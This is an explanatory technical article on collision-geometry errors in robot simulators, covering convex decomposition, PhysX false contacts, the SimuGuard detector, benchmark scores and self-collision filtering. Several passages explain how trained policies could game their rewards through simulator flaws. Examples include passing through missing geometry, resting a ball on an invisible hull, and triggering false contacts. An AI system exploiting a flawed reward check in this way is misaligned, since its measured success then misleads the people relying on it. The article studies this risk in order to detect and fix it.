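Users control CoACD mainly through its threshold. Bazel's *coacd 1.0.11*, a package page that reproduces the tool's instructions, lists a range of 0.01 to 1 and a default of 0.05. These values are relative to the object's size, so the same threshold allows a larger error on a cabinet than on a mug. Since April 2026, users have also been able to set the threshold in meters.

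Wei and colleagues suggest reading the threshold as the amount by which a shape may thicken. Around a hole, the material can thicken inward from all sides. At the 0.01 m threshold used in an example in the instructions, the plate's 8 mm concavity passes the first check, so CoACD returns a solid plate without making any cuts.

According to CoACD's instructions, some hulls may also exceed the threshold if the user limits the number of pieces, because CoACD keeps merging pieces to meet that limit.

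The threshold applies to the whole mesh. *Empart* (2025) criticizes existing methods because a user cannot ask for a tight fit around a hole and a loose one elsewhere. Tight fits are therefore difficult even for CoACD. Bronars and colleagues tested a 16 mm hole with clearances down to 0.02 mm. They compared their own generator, which builds the plate from exact convex pieces around the hole, with CoACD, V-HACD and MuJoCo's signed distance field for meshes. CoACD and V-HACD left wall material inside the hole, and finer settings reduced the error without removing it. The distance field missed contacts and rounded the rim. In one test, a centered peg with 0.1 mm of clearance dropped through their plate, but it stopped on the rim or jammed with every other method at default settings. The test favors a tool designed to keep a specified region empty, and an arbitrary mesh does not specify such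 a region, but the results still show that default settings can fail at tight clearances.

### V-HACD and newer methods

V-HACD is older than CoACD, and many game engines and simulators adopted it. It converts the mesh into small cubes called voxels, then greedily cuts the voxels with planes, using volume to measure concavity. The voxels, the greedy cuts, and the volume measure can each distort or close a hole in the collision shape.

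Voxelization loses small details. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 64 voxels per side. On a plate 10 cm wide, each voxel would be 1.6 mm wide, three times the clearance in the peg example. Slanted and curved surfaces become staircases, so V-HACD can mistake a convex shape for a concave one and cut it up. ManKier's manual page for *TestVHACD* recommends ten million voxels for accurate results, but if they fill a cube 10 cm on a side, each is still about 0.46 mm wide.

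An error measure based on volume gives little weight to small openings. If a hole takes up 2.6 percent of a plate 10 cm square, a tolerance of 3 percent would allow V-HACD to fill it. According to Wei and colleagues, V-HACD tends to close holes with thin, flat pieces, so it fills the finger rings of scissors, the slots of toasters and the spouts of kettles.

On 2,346 models of furniture and other household objects, V-HACD at fine settings produced an average of 44.6 convex pieces, while CoACD produced 20.1 with similar average concavity. CoACD took about 253 seconds per shape and V-HACD about 206. The comparison uses CoACD's own concavity measure, which favors CoACD, and a comparison by volume might be closer. A notice reproduced on Project Awesome's *V-HACD* says the project has ended and directs users to CoACD.

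More recent work mostly aims to make decomposition faster. *VisACD* runs part of the computation on a graphics processor and is about twice as fast as CoACD, according to *CuACD* (2026). *CuACD* runs all of it on the graphics processor and reports a speedup of more than ten times. Faster decomposition makes finer thresholds practical, but the extra pieces they produce still add work to every time step.

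### Missing material and extra material

A collision shape can have missing material, where the object is solid but the shape is empty, so other bodies can pass through. It can also have extra material, where the object is empty but the shape is solid, so it can block or support other bodies in what looks like empty space.

Convex decomposition mostly adds material, because each hull contains its whole piece of the mesh. Only other steps, such as rounding to voxels or reducing the number of corners on a hull, remove material. Distance grids can lose thin walls, and hand-placed boxes can leave gaps.

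A policy can exploit either error. For example, a robot rewarded for touching a cup in a cabinet could reach straight through a side panel that is missing from the grid. Neither a shorter time step nor continuous collision detection would help, because the grid has no surface there to detect.

A collision shape that extends beyond the visible object gives a policy extra surfaces to push on, grip or rest on. Suppose a robot earns reward for keeping a ball within 5 cm of the center of a bowl. If the bowl's collision shape is its convex hull, the ball can rest on the hull's invisible flat top, and the robot can earn the reward without putting the ball inside the bowl.

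Extra material in a collision shape is easier to notice when it blocks a task, because the policy fails in training and someone looks for the cause. If the extra material supports the robot, or a gap lets the robot through, the reward can rise and training looks successful.

Measuring the distance between the collision and visual meshes does not always reveal how the collision shape is wrong. *Real-IKEA* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the average distance from points on the collision surface to the visual surface, and from points on the visual surface to the collision surface. Both distances are unsigned, so a shape that is 1 mm too large scores about the same as one that is 1 mm too small. Measuring in both directions does help when a whole part is missing. If a mug's collision shape lacks its handle, nearly all the remaining collision surface still lies on the mug, but the points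 on the visual handle are far from any collision surface. An average can also hide a small cover over a large opening, so Wei and colleagues use the worst distance.

### Evidence from trained policies

Wei and colleagues tested how filled handles affect reinforcement learning by training a simulated robot arm to open 49 drawers on 25 cabinets, with a separate policy for each drawer. They counted a drawer as a success if the arm opened it in five trials. The arm opened 49 percent of the drawers with collision shapes from V-HACD, which filled the openings behind the handles, and 80 percent with shapes from CoACD. It often slipped off the filled handles because it could not hook its fingers behind them, so the extra material made the task harder and the policies could not exploit it.

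Xu and colleagues studied drawers that resist being pulled. A scripted grip that relied on friction opened every drawer at low resistance and none at high resistance. People controlling the gripper remotely opened every drawer with a loop-shaped handle, even at high resistance, because they could put a gripper finger through the loop. Policies trained on simplified collision meshes learned to pull by friction, while those trained on accurate meshes learned to hook the handle. This last comparison is qualitative, so it shows that the geometry can change which strategy a policy learns, but not how much accurate geometry improves the success rate. Accurate meshes also take more computation to simulate, since Xu and colleagues used hundreds of convex pieces per object.

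Han, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *LYRIC*, trained simulated human characters to carry objects such as chairs and floor lamps. They found that the collision shapes supplied with InterMimic, an earlier system, represented thin parts such as poles too coarsely, so a hand could make contact in the simulator while appearing to be some distance from the object. For example, if a single convex hull enclosed a floor lamp with a base 15 cm in radius and a shade 20 cm in radius, the hull would have a radius of 17.5 cm halfway up, and a hand would stop more than 16 cm from a pole 1 cm in radius. The reward in *LYRIC* depends partly on finger contacts, so with such a shape a policy could earn some of it without the hand reaching the visible pole.

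Han and colleagues regenerated the shapes with CoACD, using a threshold of 0.03, at most 16 pieces per object and at most 64 corners per piece. The limit on corners has little effect. For example, a pole 4 cm thick with 32 corners at each end is too thin by at most 0.1 mm on each side. The limit on pieces matters more, because it can override the threshold on complicated objects. Han and colleagues trained both their own policy and the InterMimic policies on the new shapes. This makes their comparison fair, but it doesn't show how much the old shapes affected training.

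Errors in a collision shape can go unnoticed if training and testing use the same shape. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, found that policies trained on altered collision meshes succeeded in about 89 percent of simulated grasps, but their success rate fell by about 56 percentage points when the correct geometry was restored. On a real robot, the average drop was about 62 points across three objects.

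## Contacts reported where none exist

Thin geometry also causes the opposite of tunneling, false contacts, in which the simulator reports contact between bodies that do not touch. A false contact can throw an object away from a wall it never reached.

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced this error in simulated robot benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the share of episodes that succeed. In one episode, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. PhysX reported no overlap at one time step, then reported at the next, 4 ms later, that the can was 27.5 mm deep in the basket wall. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s while no part of the robot touched it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The jump took only one step, so it fell between video frames and the video doesn't show the cause.

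### How SimuGuard finds an ejection

Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a plugin that attaches to a benchmark's evaluation program. Before each time step, it records the commands to the robot's joints. After the step, it records the position and velocity of every body, and the impulse and penetration depth of every contact. In one check, all 59 tracked objects followed identical paths with SimuGuard on and off.

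SimuGuard then looks in three stages for ejections, which Zhou and colleagues call contact artifacts. An ejection is motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity explains.

1. It selects objects that touched another body in the last 40 ms, move faster than 0.5 m/s, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms step. Gravity alone adds only 0.04 m/s in that time. Within 240 ms the object must also travel 4 cm and either fly free for 16 ms or keep colliding violently with its container.
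2. It removes falls. An object that drops by $\Delta z$ reaches a speed of $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$, and SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast. After a 20 cm drop, that means more than about 3 m/s.
3. It removes motion that the robot passes on through another body, such as bread inside a basket that the robot shoves. The object must move at least 1.5 times as fast as any body that was touching both it and the robot.

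### Exact replay and reruns

An ejection in a failed episode may not have caused the failure. To test whether it did, SimuGuard repeats the episode with one thing changed. It rebuilds the scene and applies the recorded joint commands from the first step, because PhysX does not restore contacts exactly from a saved state and the paths then drift apart by millimeters to centimeters. Zhou and colleagues replayed 96 failed episodes, 2.42 million steps in all, and every recorded number matched.

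The replay must also restore values that the benchmark's code uses outside the physics simulation. For example, the success check in these tasks reads the commanded gripper opening. When replays of a bowl-stacking task did not restore that value, only 7 of 12 reproduced the original outcome.

Zhou and colleagues replayed 21 failed episodes of the can task, changing one simulator setting per replay 0.1 s before the first ejection so that everything earlier stayed identical. Making the can ten times heavier turned 14 of the failures into successes, and giving the solver more iterations did so for 12. Limiting the depenetration velocity, the speed at which the simulator pushes overlapping bodies apart, to 1 m/s turned 18 into successes. Reducing the contact offset from 10 mm to 1 mm did so for 19, which pointed to collision detection as the source.

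### The triangle that PhysX discards

Across 99 ejections in the can task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two convex pieces involved were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 mm during the step, so motion could not have caused the reported overlap.

PhysX finds the closest points of two convex pieces with GJK, which builds up a triangle from differences between their corners. If the three corners lie almost on a line, the triangle has no reliable perpendicular direction, so the program treats it as degenerate and continues with a line segment. PhysX 5.3.1 does this whenever

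$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the corners and the length of the cross product is twice the triangle's area. The constant, about $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, is the relative precision of a 32-bit number, but PhysX compares it with a quantity in meters to the fourth power. Taking the square root and halving it gives an area of 173 mm². PhysX discards every smaller triangle, including a well-shaped right triangle with two sides of 18 mm.

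The test fails for small parts because it measures size rather than shape. For a right triangle with two sides of 10 cm, the left-hand side is $10^{-4}$, about 840 times the threshold. If every length shrinks to a tenth, the left-hand side falls by a factor of 10,000 and ends up 12 times below the threshold, although the triangle's angles have not changed. A test of shape would divide by the lengths of the sides:

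$$\frac{|ab \times ac|^2}{|ab|^2\,|ac|^2} = \sin^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle at $a$. This ratio is the same at any size.

Convex decomposition produces parts small enough to fall below the threshold. The can in this task consists of 22 convex pieces and the basket of 54, and the wall piece in the first example measures 12 by 20 by 15 mm. GJK can form only small triangles from two small pieces. Even a long triangle with a 96 mm base counts as degenerate if its height is under 3.6 mm. A finer decomposition follows a thin wall more closely, but its smaller pieces are more prone to this error.

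Once PhysX discards a triangle that it needs, a false contact can arise in a few steps:

1. The distance estimate stops improving, and GJK leaves through an exit meant for degenerate cases.
2. That exit returns two points that are not the closest ones, and it skips the check that the pieces are within the contact offset.
3. PhysX selects the faces on which those points lie. One of them is on the far side of its piece, so its normal points away from the other piece.
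4. PhysX measures the separation from the plane of that far face and reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as overlap.

If the gap is 15 mm and the piece is 6 mm thick, PhysX reports 21 mm of overlap. A wider gap gives a deeper false overlap. The contact normal also reverses. It pointed the right way in all 1,958 contacts between can and basket one step before an ejection, but the wrong way in 34 of the 35 traced contacts that started an ejection.

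According to Zhou and colleagues, PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to $2^{-46}$, the square of the old value. This reduced the area of the smallest triangle PhysX accepts from 173 mm² to 0.06 mm², and the minimum side length of the right triangle from 18.6 mm to 0.35 mm. The threshold is still absolute, so parts a third of a millimeter across could in principle bring the error back.

Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by running the PhysX contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions. Version 5.3.1 returned all 20 false contacts they had traced. Changing only the threshold eliminated all 20 and left the depth of four real contacts unchanged. They then made the same change in a copy of SAPIEN, the simulator that runs these tasks, whose release 3.0.3 still contains PhysX 5.3.1. With a scripted controller run on 60 scenes per task, the number of episodes with ejections fell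 from 18 to 1 on the can task and from 6 to 0 on a task of stacking three bowls.

### Depenetration velocity and its limit

PhysX removes the false overlap within one step, which throws the can. Removing a depth $d$ in a time step $h$ takes a speed of $d/h$, so removing 21.5 mm in 4 ms takes 5.4 m/s. The measured change in velocity was 4.36 m/s. Single ejections can be much faster than $d/h$. In the first example, removing the 27.5 mm overlap would need only 6.9 m/s, but the can left at 22 m/s.

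Real overlaps can have the same effect. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that bodies may explode if they are created in overlap or if the time step suddenly becomes much shorter. Removing a 5 mm overlap in one step takes a speed of 0.3 m/s if the step is a sixtieth of a second, but 5 m/s if it is 1 ms. NVIDIA recommends setting a maximum depenetration velocity. According to Unity's *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, very large values can make collisions unstable, and values that are too small may leave the bodies stuck together.

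A limit on how fast PhysX separates overlapping bodies only helps if it is low enough for the time step. An example in the NVIDIA manual for the affected version uses 5 m/s. With 4 ms steps, this lets PhysX remove 20 mm of overlap per step, almost the whole median false overlap. The sample code in NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* sets the limit to 100 m/s at 120 steps a second, which allows 83 cm per step for cones that are 1 m tall.

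To measure the effect of the limit separately from the false contact, Zhou and colleagues placed the can at rest in 300 positions near the one it held before the ejection and ran the simulation without a robot. The can really overlapped the basket in nearly all of these positions. The team counted it as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Thrown | Exit speed | Distance |
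|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, limit of 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, limit of 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contact | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

MuJoCo's default soft contact spreads the correction over about 39 ms, or roughly ten steps. A stiffer contact loses much of that protection. Bullet behaves similarly. It pushed the can out of a 20 mm overlap at 1.02 m/s by default and at 10.22 m/s with stronger error correction.

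NVIDIA also suggests more velocity iterations, which the PhysX solver runs in addition to position iterations. The table does not show whether this works, because Zhou and colleagues raised both together. In a separate test with a 20 mm overlap, raising only the position iterations to 32 increased the speed from 4.20 to 11.92 m/s.

In PhysX with the benchmark's settings, exit speed also depended on the depth of the overlap, with a median of 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm and 9.4 m/s for deeper ones.

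### What the ejections did to benchmark scores

The can task belongs to RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. Zhou and colleagues ran two models on it: LingBot-VA, which predicts future video together with the robot's actions, and HyVLA, which maps camera images and an instruction to actions. Ejections were concentrated in five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes on those tasks, and 40 of the failures contained an ejection. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of its 146 failures contained one. HyVLA failed 10 times on the five tasks, and 6 of those failures contained an ejection.

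RoboTwin's scripted expert, a controller that knows the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. Of its 22 failures in the can task, 16 contained an ejection, and 13 of those 16 became successes with the limit. Poor perception or poor learning cannot explain these failures. RoboTwin also scores policies only on scenes where the expert succeeds, so its tests leave out some of the scenes most prone to ejections.

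With the smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, against 89 with the original engine. The number of episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to 0. The gain in successes is less certain than the disappearance of the ejections. The two runs shared 83 scenes, and LingBot-VA succeeded on 8 of them only in the repaired engine and on 2 only in the original. If the engines were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. In 200 further episodes per engine, HyVLA succeeded 179 times with the original and 196 times with the repaired one. On 39 other tasks, the repair made almost no difference to LingBot-VA, which succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes with it and 721 without it.

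Many benchmarks cannot be rerun in a repaired engine, so Zhou and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the original episodes. LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes. Ejections occurred in 59 episodes, 19 of which were successes. If all 59 had failed, the success rate would be 197/260, or 75.8 percent. If all 59 had succeeded, it would be 98.5 percent. Each scoring method adds an assumption that determines a value in this range.

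| Score | Treatment of episodes with an ejection | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Count them as recorded | Every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | Repeat the recorded actions with a brief limit on the ejected object | The policy would still have chosen those actions | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclusion | Leave them out | They were no harder or easier than the rest | 98.0% | 95.6% |
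| New episodes | Run the policy again with the limit always on | The limit changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

With the limit always on, LingBot-VA's successes on a task of placing objects in a basket fell from 18 of 20 to 10 of 20. Applying the limit only briefly is safer, since it changed no outcome in 133 episodes without an ejection.

Zhou and colleagues use the replay score as their main estimate because it keeps the policy's recorded actions. But exclusion came closer to the scores in the repaired engine, where LingBot-VA reached 98 percent and HyVLA 94. This is probably because the replay slows the false contact without removing it, and the recorded actions cannot adapt to where the object goes next. Of LingBot-VA's 19 successes with an ejection, 10 became failures in the replay.

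### Where the detector is unreliable

Five robotics engineers, who were not told where the clips came from, judged 37 of 40 detected events in the can task physically implausible, and none of 20 clips chosen to look misleading. The detector did worse on two other benchmarks that run PhysX on graphics processors. Of the flags that a reviewer checked, only 26 percent were real on RoboLab and 30 percent on RoboDojo. Many false alarms on RoboLab came from a shelf rack that slid on a table. The reviewer found only one missed event in 200 unflagged episodes.

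The detector is therefore most useful for choosing episodes for a person to check. Zhou and colleagues corrected the RoboLab scores after human review, and they rose only from 28.1 to 28.5 percent for one policy and from 8.8 to 9.1 percent for another.

The smaller threshold also does not remove every false contact. In a RoboDojo episode, a tube tipped over the edge of a rack whose wall was 2 to 5 mm thick. PhysX paired the tube with the far side of the wall, and the tube flew off at 4.31 m/s. The episode used PhysX's GPU code, which does not use the GJK threshold. In a similar event, the false contact disappeared when Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX on the CPU, or when they built the rack from convex pieces instead of a triangle mesh. MuJoCo can also report a wrong depth. In one episode it reported a contact 242.8 mm deep between a mug and a plate in a microwave, while its own distance function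 gave 1.4 mm.

### Objects that start inside their support

A scene can also begin with a real overlap. Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of the 2,000 starting states stored in LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, place objects inside the floor or the table. The deepest object is 37.7 mm inside the floor. MuJoCo pushes the objects out at up to 1.83 m/s before the robot moves. Removing a 37.7 mm overlap in one of LIBERO's 2 ms steps would require about 19 m/s, so soft contact keeps the error mild.

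The objects come to rest before the policy starts, and the success rate hardly changes. A policy succeeded in 96.2 percent of the 130 episodes that began this way and in 94.8 percent of the other 270.

An initial overlap may be invisible on screen, for example when a ball sits inside a bowl whose collision shape is its convex hull. NVIDIA advises developers to keep collision shapes apart at the start and provides a short script that lists every overlapping pair.

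### Catching on internal edges

A body sliding over a flat triangle mesh can stop at an internal edge, a side shared by two neighboring triangles, even though the surface has no obstacle there. This can happen when the simulator tests each triangle separately and treats the shared side as an exposed edge.

Suppose a box slides across a floor made of triangles and sits 0.5 mm deep in it. Once the front of the box is a distance $x$ into the next triangle, the box can get out by rising 0.5 mm or by moving back by $x$. If $x$ is less than 0.5 mm, moving back is shorter, so the normal points backward and the contact stops the box. At 1 m/s with 4 ms steps, the box moves 4 mm per step, so this happens at about one edge in eight. It is more likely at lower speeds. The box does touch the floor, but the contact has the wrong normal.

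Modeling a flat floor as a single solid box avoids the problem, but a floor made of several boxes still has it because the seams between them act like internal edges. For a mesh, the simulator can use the neighboring triangles to recognize and ignore a shared side that does not stick out.

Zhou and colleagues ran a standard test scene for internal edges in PhysX and MuJoCo, and neither simulator made a body move faster than gravity allows. The test cannot rule out bodies catching on internal edges, which slows them down.

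### Could a policy learn to use a false contact?

A false contact can create energy. In the first example, the 10 g can gained 2.4 joules, enough to lift it about 24 m. A policy rewarded for throwing an object far or fast could benefit if it found a pose that reliably triggers the error. Evolved creatures have gained energy from other contact errors.

In the container tasks, the policy usually loses its reward when this error occurs, so training would more likely teach a policy to avoid the poses that trigger it. Zhou and colleagues returned control to LingBot-VA one second before the ejection in each of 21 failed episodes, without changing the physics. The policy succeeded in 10 of them because it samples its actions at random and often missed the pose that caused the ejection. Reinforcement learning could use this variation to teach a policy to avoid such poses, or to seek them if the reward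 favored the ejection.

The success check can also accidentally reward an ejection, because an ejected can may land back in the basket. In the can task, 16 successful episodes contained an ejection. Objects that stick to an open gripper could be more useful to a policy than ejections. On RoboLab, a plate rose 10 cm while touching only one finger of a fully open gripper, and a reward for lifting the plate would count this as a lift.

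Zhou and colleagues report no policy that learned to use a false contact. They audited finished policies rather than training, so their results are little evidence of how often this happens. SimuGuard ignores objects slower than 0.5 m/s, so it would also miss gentler cases, such as a false contact that held an object up. Comparing overlap depth with motion could still reveal such a contact, because a real overlap cannot deepen by 20 mm in a step during which the bodies move 1 mm.

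## Body pairs that are never tested, including self-collision

When a collision filter excludes a pair of bodies from testing, the simulator records no contact between them at any speed or time step, however deeply they overlap. A finer collision mesh or continuous collision detection does not help, because both improve a test that the simulator never runs. On a robot, most filters concern self-collision, which is contact between two links of the same robot. With self-collision off, a simulated humanoid can swing one leg through the other.

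### Writing a filter in MuJoCo

MuJoCo gives each collision shape two integers, `contype` and `conaffinity`, and compares them bit by bit. Two shapes can collide only if

$$(\text{contype}_1 \,\&\, \text{conaffinity}_2) \;\text{ or }\; (\text{contype}_2 \,\&\, \text{conaffinity}_1)$$

is not zero, where & keeps the bits that are 1 in both numbers. Both integers are 1 by default, so every pair passes.

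Suppose a designer wants the legs of a two-legged robot to touch the floor and each other, but wants no other self-collision. These values do it, with the binary form in brackets:

| Shape | contype | conaffinity |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0 (00) | 1 (01) |
| Torso | 1 (01) | 0 (00) |
| Left leg | 3 (11) | 0 (00) |
| Right leg | 1 (01) | 2 (10) |

The left leg's contype and the right leg's conaffinity share the second bit, so the legs collide. The torso's contype shares no bit with either leg's conaffinity, so the torso and the legs can overlap, and an arm with the torso's values would pass through the torso and both legs. If the designer types 0 instead of 2 for the right leg's conaffinity, the model still runs and the robot still stands on the floor, but the legs pass through each other.

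MuJoCo also skips contact between shapes on the same body, and between a parent body and its child, meaning two bodies that a joint connects directly. The parent-child rule doesn't apply when the parent is the world, so a body attached to the world can still hit the floor. Bodies fixed together without a joint count as one body for these rules. If a foot is fixed rigidly to a shin, for example, MuJoCo skips contact between the foot and the thigh, even if a real foot could reach the thigh when the knee folds.

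A designer can turn off the parent-child rule, or exclude individual pairs of bodies from testing with an `exclude` element. A `pair` element names two shapes to test regardless of the bitmasks and the parent-child rule. MuJoCo shapes also have a group number, but it has no effect on contact, according to URLab's *Geometry & Collision*, a guide to using MuJoCo inside the Unreal game engine.

### Self-collision settings in other simulators

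In Newton, by contrast, group numbers do decide contact. Two shapes with positive numbers collide only if the numbers match, two with negative numbers collide only if the numbers differ, and a shape with a positive number collides with any shape that has a negative one. Group 0 turns contact off. A separate option, `enable_self_collisions`, sets self-collision for a whole robot when a user loads it, and Newton skips parent-child pairs by default. Genesis also skips neighboring links and uses the same two bitmasks as MuJoCo.

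In PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet, users can turn on self-collision when loading a robot by setting the `URDF_USE_SELF_COLLISION` flag. Adding `URDF_USE_SELF_COLLISION_EXCLUDE_ALL_PARENTS` leaves out pairs made of a link and any link above it in the chain.

In Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA simulator for training on graphics processors, two shapes do not collide if their filters share a bit, which is the opposite of MuJoCo's convention. The setting `self_collisions` in legged_gym, a widely copied training program for walking robots, follows Isaac Gym's convention, so 0 turns self-collision on and 1 turns it off. This setting cannot exclude individual pairs of links. In the forum thread *Self-collision detection exclude all parents links/bodies*, users ask for a way to do that in URDF, the usual file format for robots. The suggested workaround was to use MuJoCo's file format, but Isaac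 Gym's importer for it accepted only simple shapes, not meshes. In another thread, *How to enforce self-collisions with Franka?*, a user changed Isaac Gym's example for a Franka robot arm so that the hand moved back 50 cm instead of 10 cm, and found that the simulator did not enforce self-collisions.

In Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's current training framework, the option `enabled_self_collisions` defaults to `None`, which leaves the setting in the robot's own file unchanged, according to *Source code for isaaclab.sim.schemas.schemas_cfg*. A training script that does not mention self-collision can therefore run with it on or off, depending on that file. In *RL Policy Deployment on Isaac Sim fails*, a user printed a configuration for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot that sets the option to false.

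### Why designers switch pairs off

Neighboring links usually overlap constantly at their joint, because the collision shapes of a thigh and a shin, for example, both cover the knee. If the simulator tested this pair, it would push the links apart while the joint held them together. NVIDIA's *Robot Self-Collision Detector* describes the result as unwanted contact forces that destabilize the robot. The tool lists every pair of links that overlap in the current pose, and the user ticks the pairs to exclude from collision testing. The list is empty if self-collision is off for the whole robot, so a user could wrongly conclude that no links overlap.

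cuRobo's *Robot Self-Collision*, from the manual of a program that plans robot motions, adds pairs that can never meet because of how the robot is built, such as two links at opposite ends of a short rigid frame. Skipping these saves time and loses nothing, provided that the designer is right about the robot's range of motion.

Another reason is the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of links. A robot with 20 links has 190 pairs. If the joints connect the links without loops, 19 of these pairs are parent and child, which leaves 171. The same calculation for a robot with 40 links leaves 741. Training programs also simulate thousands of copies at once, and 4,096 copies of the 20-link robot have about 700,000 pairs to check at every time step.

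The parallel copies of an environment also need a collision filter, since they often occupy the same space in the simulated world. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) reports that an undocumented bug made Isaac Gym register collisions between robots in supposedly isolated copies, which greatly increased memory use and slowed training. The team reduced the problem by duplicating the terrain and spreading out the robots' starting positions.

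Some designers avoid self-collision by shrinking the collision shapes instead of filtering pairs. *What parameters to tune to stabilize collisions* describes a humanoid that JJJK was training to open a door in PyBullet. The robot kept flying off at random moments, and changing the time step and solver settings did not help. Replacing the robot model stopped the problem, but the new model's only collision shapes were small spheres near the joints. JJJK could drag the uncovered parts of the limbs into a wall, and they could pass through the door too. Contact forces may not have caused the original instability, because another user noticed that the old model also lacked joint limits.

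### What filtering saves

*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of training environments for MJX, the version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors. MJX gains little from a broad phase because JAX, the software it is built on, requires the size of every array to be fixed in advance. The time spent on contacts therefore depends on how many contacts are possible, whether or not any occur, and the direct way to reduce it is to remove pairs from the model.

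In the joystick tasks, where a robot learns to walk at a commanded speed and direction, Zakka and colleagues keep collision shapes only on the feet. The other walking-robot tasks use simple shapes over the full body. The table gives training speed on one A100 graphics processor for two four-legged robots, the Unitree Go1 and Boston Dynamics' Spot.

| Task | Collision shapes | Training steps per second |
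|---|---|---|
| Go1, joystick on flat ground | Feet only | 417,451 |
| Go1, handstand | Full body | 204,416 |
| Go1, getting up | Full body | 96,173 |
| Spot, joystick on flat ground | Feet only | 404,931 |
| Spot, getting up | Full body | 266,792 |

The feet-only tasks run 1.5 to 4.3 times as fast, but the filter does not explain all of that speedup. Two Go1 tasks with full-body shapes differ in speed by a factor of 2.1, so the task itself has a large effect. Running the same task twice with only the pair list changed would isolate the filter's effect.

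Among simpler tasks, Zakka and colleagues also turned off contact for a simulated swimmer and fish, and they limited contact points and shape pairs to 8 each in three humanoid tasks. Unlike a filter, such a limit can drop different pairs depending on the pose.

NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Performance Optimization Handbook* similarly recommends turning off self-collision for a wheeled robot but not for a complex hand, whose fingers would sink into one another. It describes the possible speedup as substantial but gives no figure. According to Isaac Sim's *Simulation Performance*, Isaac Lab's developers kept the collision shapes on the knees and feet of ANYmal-C, a four-legged robot, and removed those on the other parts of its legs.

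### Policies whose limbs can cross

Papers describe the risk of crossing limbs more often than they measure it. The closest case is *SPiDR* (2025), which proposes a method for keeping policies safe when they move from simulation to a real robot. It trained policies on the Go1 joystick task with feet-only collision shapes, and it warns that excessive joint motion can make the legs collide even when no joint reaches its limit. The shins and thighs have no collision shapes in this task, so the simulator would neither stop nor record a collision between them.

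*SPiDR* addresses self-collision by constraining joint positions during training, then tests each policy on a real Go1 in ten trials. Joint angles are practical to constrain because the real robot measures them accurately, but they only indirectly measure the distance between body parts. Suppose two legs 40 cm long and 10 cm thick hang from hips 20 cm apart. If both swing inward equally, they touch at about 7 degrees. If one stays vertical, the other can swing inward 14 degrees, and if one swings outward as far as the other swings inward, they never touch. A fixed limit on each joint would have to be about 7 degrees inward to prevent every collision, which would also forbid many harmless poses.

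Feet-only training often works on hardware anyway. The joystick policies of Zakka and colleagues walked on the real Go1, including outdoors on grass and concrete, and on three real humanoids. Their training reward discourages leg crossing by penalizing joint torque, energy use, and distance from a default pose. Crossing the legs moves the robot away from that pose, so a policy would have to gain reward elsewhere to make up for the penalty.

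Policies that imitate human motion have a more direct reason to cross limbs, because the recorded motion may require it. Engineers first convert the human's motion into joint angles for the robot, a step called retargeting. *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026) tested retargeting on a person rolling both fists around each other in front of the chest, ten turns in ten seconds. On the RB-Y1 robot, nearly half of the converted poses were in self-collision. A safety filter that adjusts the pose to keep the arms apart reduced the share to about 1.3 percent, but it increased the computation time from 0.8 ms to 4.0 ms, and the resulting poses matched the human's arms slightly less well.

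*cuRoboV2* (2026) also tested how this problem affects training. It converted 20 seconds of running and 30 seconds of crawling for the G1 with four retargeting programs, then trained a policy on each result with five random seeds. Running involves little risk of self-collision, and a retargeting program without collision handling was good enough. Crawling requires the limbs to cross, and some converted motions made the robot's body parts overlap each other or the ground. The reward pushed the policy toward these impossible poses, which triggered resets. When the retargeting program mink checked for collisions with the robot's own body and the ground, training became more consistent, averaging 156.7 mm of joint position error and 3.4 resets.

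The resets exposed the bad reference motions. If the simulator had filtered those pairs and the training program had no other test for overlap, a policy could have copied the impossible motion accurately, which would have earned it a higher imitation reward.

Self-contact on a real robot can have causes other than a filter that skipped the pair in simulation. Zakka and colleagues trained a LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand, to turn a cube, and the index finger and thumb sometimes interlocked on the real hand. They attributed this to flex in the hardware, which even a perfect collision model would not reproduce if its links were rigid.

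### Restoring the pairs that matter

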